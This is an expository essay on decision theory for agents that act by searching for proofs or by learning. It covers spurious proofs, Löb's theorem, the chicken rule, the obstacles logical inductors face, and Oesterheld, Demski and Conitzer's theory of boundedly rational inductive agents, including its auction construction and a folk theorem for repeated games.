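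They concede that the example is slightly rigged, since the $10 is the default and only a proof can trigger the $5. An agent that treats the two bills alike and checks short proofs first will take the $10, because the honest proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Vladimir Slepnev makes U carry out a long calculation before it pays the 10. An honest proof must account for the calculation, whereas a spurious proof can omit it and stay about as short as before. Slepnev also constructs an agent that checks a proof supplied by another program and acts on it if valid. The supplier can make this agent take the worse action using only valid proofs.

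### Doing what it proves it will not do

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, presents a repair that Vladimir Nesov had suggested. The agent uses a halting oracle to find out what PA proves, and follows three steps:

1. If PA proves that A does not take some action, A takes that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, A finds a payoff that PA proves would follow from it.
3. A takes the action with the highest payoff found.

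A never has to act on the first step. If PA proved that A does not take an action, A would take that action, and PA would have proved something false.

The first step protects A in the choice between the bills. PA proves from U's code alone that taking the $10 pays 10. If PA also proved that taking the $10 pays 0, it would prove that A does not take the $10. The first step would then make A take it, so PA would again have proved something false. A can therefore find only the true payoffs, and it takes the $10.

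Slepnev uses the same argument for Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1,000. A second holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expects A to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Because the predictor runs A's code, PA proves that taking only the second box pays $1,000,000 and that taking both pays $1,000, so A takes only the second box.

The first step, which forum writers call "playing chicken with the universe", prevents PA from proving which action A takes. If PA proved that A takes the $10, it would also prove that A does not take the $5, and the first step would then make A take the $5. We can conclude that A takes the $10 only by assuming that PA's theorems are true, which PA cannot prove.

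Soares and Fallenstein get the same protection by ordering the search. Their agent asks whether any action provably leads to the best outcome, then whether any provably leads to the second best, and so on, and takes the first action it finds. With the two bills, it might first ask whether PA proves that the $5 pays 10. The answer must be no, because if it were yes, the agent would take the $5 and get 5, and PA would have proved something false. The agent then asks whether PA proves that the $10 pays 10. The answer is yes, so it takes the $10.

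The problem returns if the agent searches in the wrong order. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studies agents that check each action's possible payoffs in a fixed order and record the first one that PA proves. Suppose an agent checks 5 first for the $5, and 0 before 10 for the $10. If PA proved that the agent does not take the $10, the agent would record 5 for the $5 and 0 for the $10, and so would not take the $10. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent does not take the $10, and the agent takes the $5. Benson-Tilsen proves that only one kind of search order guarantees the best action whatever the true payoffs are. For every action, it has to start with the highest possible payoff, or with an impossibly high one that PA can prove only if it refutes the action, which amounts to playing chicken.

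Benson-Tilsen is still not satisfied with the repair, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge and might delete the first step from its code if it could.

### What the oracle does not fix

Soares and Fallenstein want a definition of the best action, so they accept that the rule needs a halting oracle. One of their objections is that the rule gives no answer if PA cannot prove how much utility the actions yield, which may happen when other agents are also searching for proofs about A.

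The rule also fails as advice to others. Suppose a program can output High, Medium or Low, for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but its code is just "output Low". PA proves that the program does not output Medium, and therefore that if it outputs Medium, it gets 3. The rule may then select Medium as the program's best option. The rule avoids this error only when A applies it to its own choice.

Predictive power can be a handicap. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Suppose a human plays against an agent, A, and knows that A can predict people. The human writes 9. A predicts this, proves that 1 is its best reply, and gets $1, while the human gets $9.

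Spurious conditionals can also persist when no proof rules out the action. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a choice in which action 2 pays 5, while action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2. PA proves that "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 10" is equivalent to the consistency of PA. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5, although action 1 would pay 10 because PA is consistent. PA even proves that if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 0, because it proves that the agent takes action 1 only if PA is inconsistent.

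Slepnev's first step does not reliably prevent this. The stage method for matches between modal agents shows that Slepnev's agent gets 10 here if it checks action 2 first, but only 5 if it checks action 1 first. Slepnev claims only that the agent takes whichever action PA proves to be best, and here which action that is depends on the order in which the agent's code checks them.

### When the search has a limit

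An agent A without an oracle has to stop searching for proofs at some point. If A always halts, PA proves which action it takes, and so proves every conditional about the other actions, including that taking the $5 would pay a million dollars. A is safe only if all such proofs are too long for it to find.

Vladimir Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, considers a limited version of the first step. Suppose the proof that the $10 pays 10 has L characters, and A searches for payoff proofs of up to N characters. If one of those proofs showed that the $10 pays 0, the two together would prove, in slightly more than L + N characters, that A does not take the $10. So if A first checks all proofs of up to that length, and takes any action they rule out, no spurious proof about the $10 can have N or fewer characters.

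The programmer therefore has to know L, which depends on U. Slepnev similarly calls the limit a "magic constant" because U's code alone does not determine it. Raising the limits also changes A's code, which may make the honest proof longer, so some designs may have no sufficient limit. If L is greater than N, A never finds the honest proof and has nothing to act on.

### Acting on a logical inductor's credences

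An agent that lacks a proof could use its credences to compare the expected payoffs of its actions. It would usually do this by conditioning on each action, but the result is undefined for an action that the agent is certain not to take. If the agent is uncertain about its own action, the result is well defined but may not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always turns left and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly, because a damaged agent would do many other things badly, so it turns left.

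In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer note that this approach also fails with logical inductors, because of two obstacles Scott Garrabrant described in 2017.

First, an agent gets no evidence about actions it never takes. Suppose it chooses between the $5 and $10 bills every day, and one trader in the logical inductor starts with most of the money. This trader bets that the $5 will pay 5 if the agent takes it, and that the $10 will pay 0 if the agent takes that instead. Each bet is cancelled if the agent doesn't take the bill in question. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5. The first bet is correct and the second is cancelled, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day. The agent can therefore take the $5 every day, even though the prices satisfy the logical induction criterion.

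An inductor avoids this particular mistake if it gives credence 1 to everything already proved and keeps its credences consistent with propositional logic, because it is easy to prove that taking the $10 pays 10. These conditions don't help when the consequences of an action take too long to prove.

Another remedy is to explore. If the agent's credence that it will take some action falls below a small number ε, it takes that action. This resembles playing chicken, and it makes the agent take the $10 on all but a fraction of at most about ε of days. But some actions are too dangerous to try even occasionally, and an action can have different effects when nobody expects it. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A rare, random theft might go unpunished, but a policy of stealing would lose the agent the job.

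Garrabrant makes the problem precise by adding a bonus of $100 times the inductor's credence that the agent will take the $5. With ε = 0.01, an agent that almost always took the $5 would get about $104 a day. But each day's bonus is fixed before the agent chooses, so taking the $10 earns $5 more than taking the $5. The agent learns this through exploration and ends up taking the $10 almost every day, for a total of about $11 a day.

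The second obstacle concerns facts that the agent has worked out but a predictor has not. Each day the agent knows the value of a random bit, 0 or 1, before it chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets $100 times the predictor's credence that it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. The predictor is very accurate but does not know the bit. The best policy is to take the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1, which pays $5 on half the days and $110 on the other half, an average of $57.50. But when the bit is 0, the agent earns $5 less that day by taking the $5, so it learns to take the $10 every time and averages only about $10.

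A Bayesian agent could solve this by choosing a policy according to its prior, before it learned the bit. That is the "updateless" part of updateless decision theory. But Garrabrant points out that a logical inductor has no comparable prior to go back to, because its credences don't come from conditioning one fixed distribution on new facts.

### Hypotheses that make promises

Oesterheld and colleagues drop credences. They consider an agent that faces an endless series of decision problems. In each round it chooses from a finite list of options, estimates its reward, and receives a reward from 0 to 1. It aims only for the highest reward in the current round. The theory assigns no reward to options the agent didn't take, so it doesn't need to specify what would have happened if the agent had taken them.

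A hypothesis is a rule that, in each round, recommends an option and promises a reward. The theory needs a fixed class of hypotheses, such as all those computable within a certain time. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, for that class if it meets two conditions.

Let eₜ be the agent's estimate in round t and rₜ its reward. The **no overestimation** condition requires that, for every ε > 0, the average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds stays below ε once T is large enough.

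Coverage requires the agent to have good evidence against any hypothesis that promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds. The evidence comes from tests, the rounds in which the agent takes the option the hypothesis recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum of reward minus promise over its tests. This record must fall without limit over the rounds in which the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate.

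Oesterheld and colleagues summarise this by saying that the agent tests each hypothesis infinitely often, but the definition requires this only for hypotheses that keep promising more than the agent expects.

A BRIA solves the repeated choice between the two bills. If the $5 gives a reward of 0.5 and the $10 a reward of 1, the hypothesis "take the $10" can promise a reward of 1. Every test yields the promised reward, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0. The agent's estimate can therefore be below 1 in only finitely many rounds. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must approach 1, so it takes the $10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds. In Garrabrant's example, the trader could discredit the $10 without loss because the agent never took it, whereas a BRIA has to take the $10 before it can reject it.

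The promises are essential to the theory. An agent that followed whichever policy had earned more in its tests might prefer a bad policy to a good one, because it had tested the good one only in rounds where every option was poor and the bad one only in rounds with good options. Judging each policy against its own promise for the same round removes this bias.

### A repeated bet on digits of π

In round t, the agent can take a sure reward xₜ or bet on the binary digit of π at position 2ᵗ. The bet gives a reward of 1 if the digit is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the sure reward alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, and the agent cannot predict these digits better than chance.

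The hypothesis "take the sure reward" can promise exactly xₜ, and following it always yields that amount. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least xₜ in all but finitely many rounds.

The hypothesis "bet on the digit" can promise 0.49. Its tests give 0.5 on average, so its record rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent cannot keep rejecting it, so the agent's estimate must eventually stay at 0.49 or more. The same argument works for every promise below 0.5.

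If a bolder hypothesis recommends the bet and predicts a payoff of 0.9, its record falls by about 0.4 per test and reaches about −40 after 100 tests. The agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis as long as it occasionally tests it again.

Together, the first two kinds of hypothesis push the agent's estimates towards at least 0.5 when the sure reward is 0.3, and at least 0.6 when it is 0.6. These average 0.55, so the agent's rewards must average at least 0.55 in the long run. The agent would average 0.5 by always betting and 0.45 by always taking the sure reward. Without predicting the digits, it can reach 0.55 only by betting when the sure reward is 0.3 and taking the sure reward when it is 0.6, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

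Oesterheld and colleagues prove general versions of these results. If there is always an option that guarantees a reward of at least Lₜ, and a program can efficiently identify that option and compute Lₜ, then in the limit the agent's average reward is at least the average of Lₜ. The same holds with probability 1 for lotteries whose rewards are independent random draws with efficiently computable means, with those means in place of Lₜ.

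On pseudo-random lotteries, the agent does at least as well as the stated means if no program with a given time budget can pick out in advance an infinite set of rounds in which the average reward differs from the average of those means. The budget has to cover the agent's own computations, because the agent decides when to test, and an agent that could predict the digits could choose unrepresentative rounds.

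### Options that depend on the choice

The theory also handles a problem in which a deterministic, logically omniscient agent cannot choose the better option. One option gives 1/2, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this very problem, and 0 otherwise. If an omniscient agent chose the first option, it would know that the second was worth 1, and if it chose the second, it would know that the second was worth 0. A BRIA learns to take the 1/2, because whenever it takes the other option it gets 0.

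Theories of learning often judge an agent by its regret, the difference between its reward and what a better option would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this standard can favor bad choices. Suppose an agent takes option 1 with probability p. Option 1 gives 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 always gives p/4 more than option 1. The agent gets 3/4 if it always takes option 1 and 1/4 if it always takes option 2. But its expected regret is p²/4, so it minimizes regret by always taking option 2.

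However, a BRIA does not overcome Garrabrant's second obstacle. Suppose one followed the best policy in the problem with the random bit and averaged $57.50. A hypothesis that always recommends the $10, and promises $110 when the bit is 1 and $10 when it is 0, would keep every promise. The agent's estimates would then have to average at least $60, which is more than it gets. It would be overestimating, so no BRIA can follow the best policy. (Dividing every amount by 110 puts the rewards between 0 and 1 and changes nothing else.)

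### An auction between hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis recommends an action and bids the reward it predicts, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent takes the highest bidder's recommended action and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so it loses wealth if the reward is less than the bid. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so one that has lost its wealth can eventually bid again.

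One suitable choice gives hypothesis i an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit over time, but the combined allowance per round shrinks towards 0. The agent's total overestimation cannot exceed the combined allowance over all rounds so far, which after a million rounds is about 24, or an average of 0.00002 per round.

A good hypothesis may take a very long time to win, though. Suppose hypothesis 1 is "take the $5" and always bids 0.5, while hypothesis 10 is "take the $10". Hypothesis 10 cannot win until its wealth reaches 0.5, which takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds with this allowance. The criterion also permits an allowance of 1/(√n × i²), which would cut the wait to about 660 rounds but allow an average overestimation of about 0.003 over a million rounds.

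If the hypotheses need at most on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the auction needs more only by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. But no BRIA can run in g(t) steps unless, from some round on, it always estimates the maximum reward or has only one option. Otherwise, some hypothesis in the class could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, so the agent would never test it. For the same reason, no program can be a BRIA for the class of all computable hypotheses. Garrabrant and colleagues' logical inductors have a similar limitation, since they always need more time than their traders.

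### Cooperation without reading code

Oesterheld and colleagues also let two BRIAs play the same game in every round, each trying to maximise its reward in that round alone. They prove a folk theorem, meaning a result that a wide range of outcomes is possible. If a pattern of joint play gives each player more than that player could guarantee with a single fixed action, some pair of BRIAs comes as close to the pattern as desired. Conversely, each player gets at least its guaranteed amount in the long run.

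In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee 1 by defecting, and mutual cooperation gives 2, so two BRIAs can learn to cooperate. The proof coordinates when the two agents test hypotheses. Suppose both always estimate 1.5 and cooperate in 96% of rounds. In the other 4%, one agent tests hypotheses that promise more than 1.5 while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 3 then gets only 1, so its record falls by 2 with each test. This gives each agent the evidence it needs to reject defection. If the tests are divided equally between the players and the two actions, both agents average 1.97 per round.

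This shows that cooperation is possible but gives little reason to expect it. The opponent has to defect in exactly the rounds that count as tests, and two independently designed agents would have no obvious reason to arrange this. The theorem also allows a pair that defects together 99% of the time and cooperates together 1%, since each player then averages 1.01. In matching pennies, a fixed choice guarantees nothing, so the theorem allows one player to win 99% of rounds. Agents with a shared reflective oracle would play the Nash equilibrium, in which each wins half. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open under what conditions BRIAs approach an equilibrium.

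### What the theory gives up

A BRIA estimates only its next reward, whereas a logical inductor assigns credences to sentences. A BRIA may therefore learn when to bet on digits of π without assigning a credence to the consistency of PA or representing how two mathematical claims are related. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a stronger criterion could restore some of a logical inductor's coherence, but leave the question open.

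The theory also guarantees nothing about a single decision. Suppose an agent has one chance to choose between a sure reward of 0.6 and a bet on the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. As in Savage's bet, the only advice the agent can get from Bayesian decision theory is to compute the digit. Most people would take the 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues can explain why a habit of betting would be a mistake if the digits are unpredictable, but their criterion allows any choice in any one round. They accept this and argue that no theory could specify the best use of a fixed amount of computing on every possible problem.
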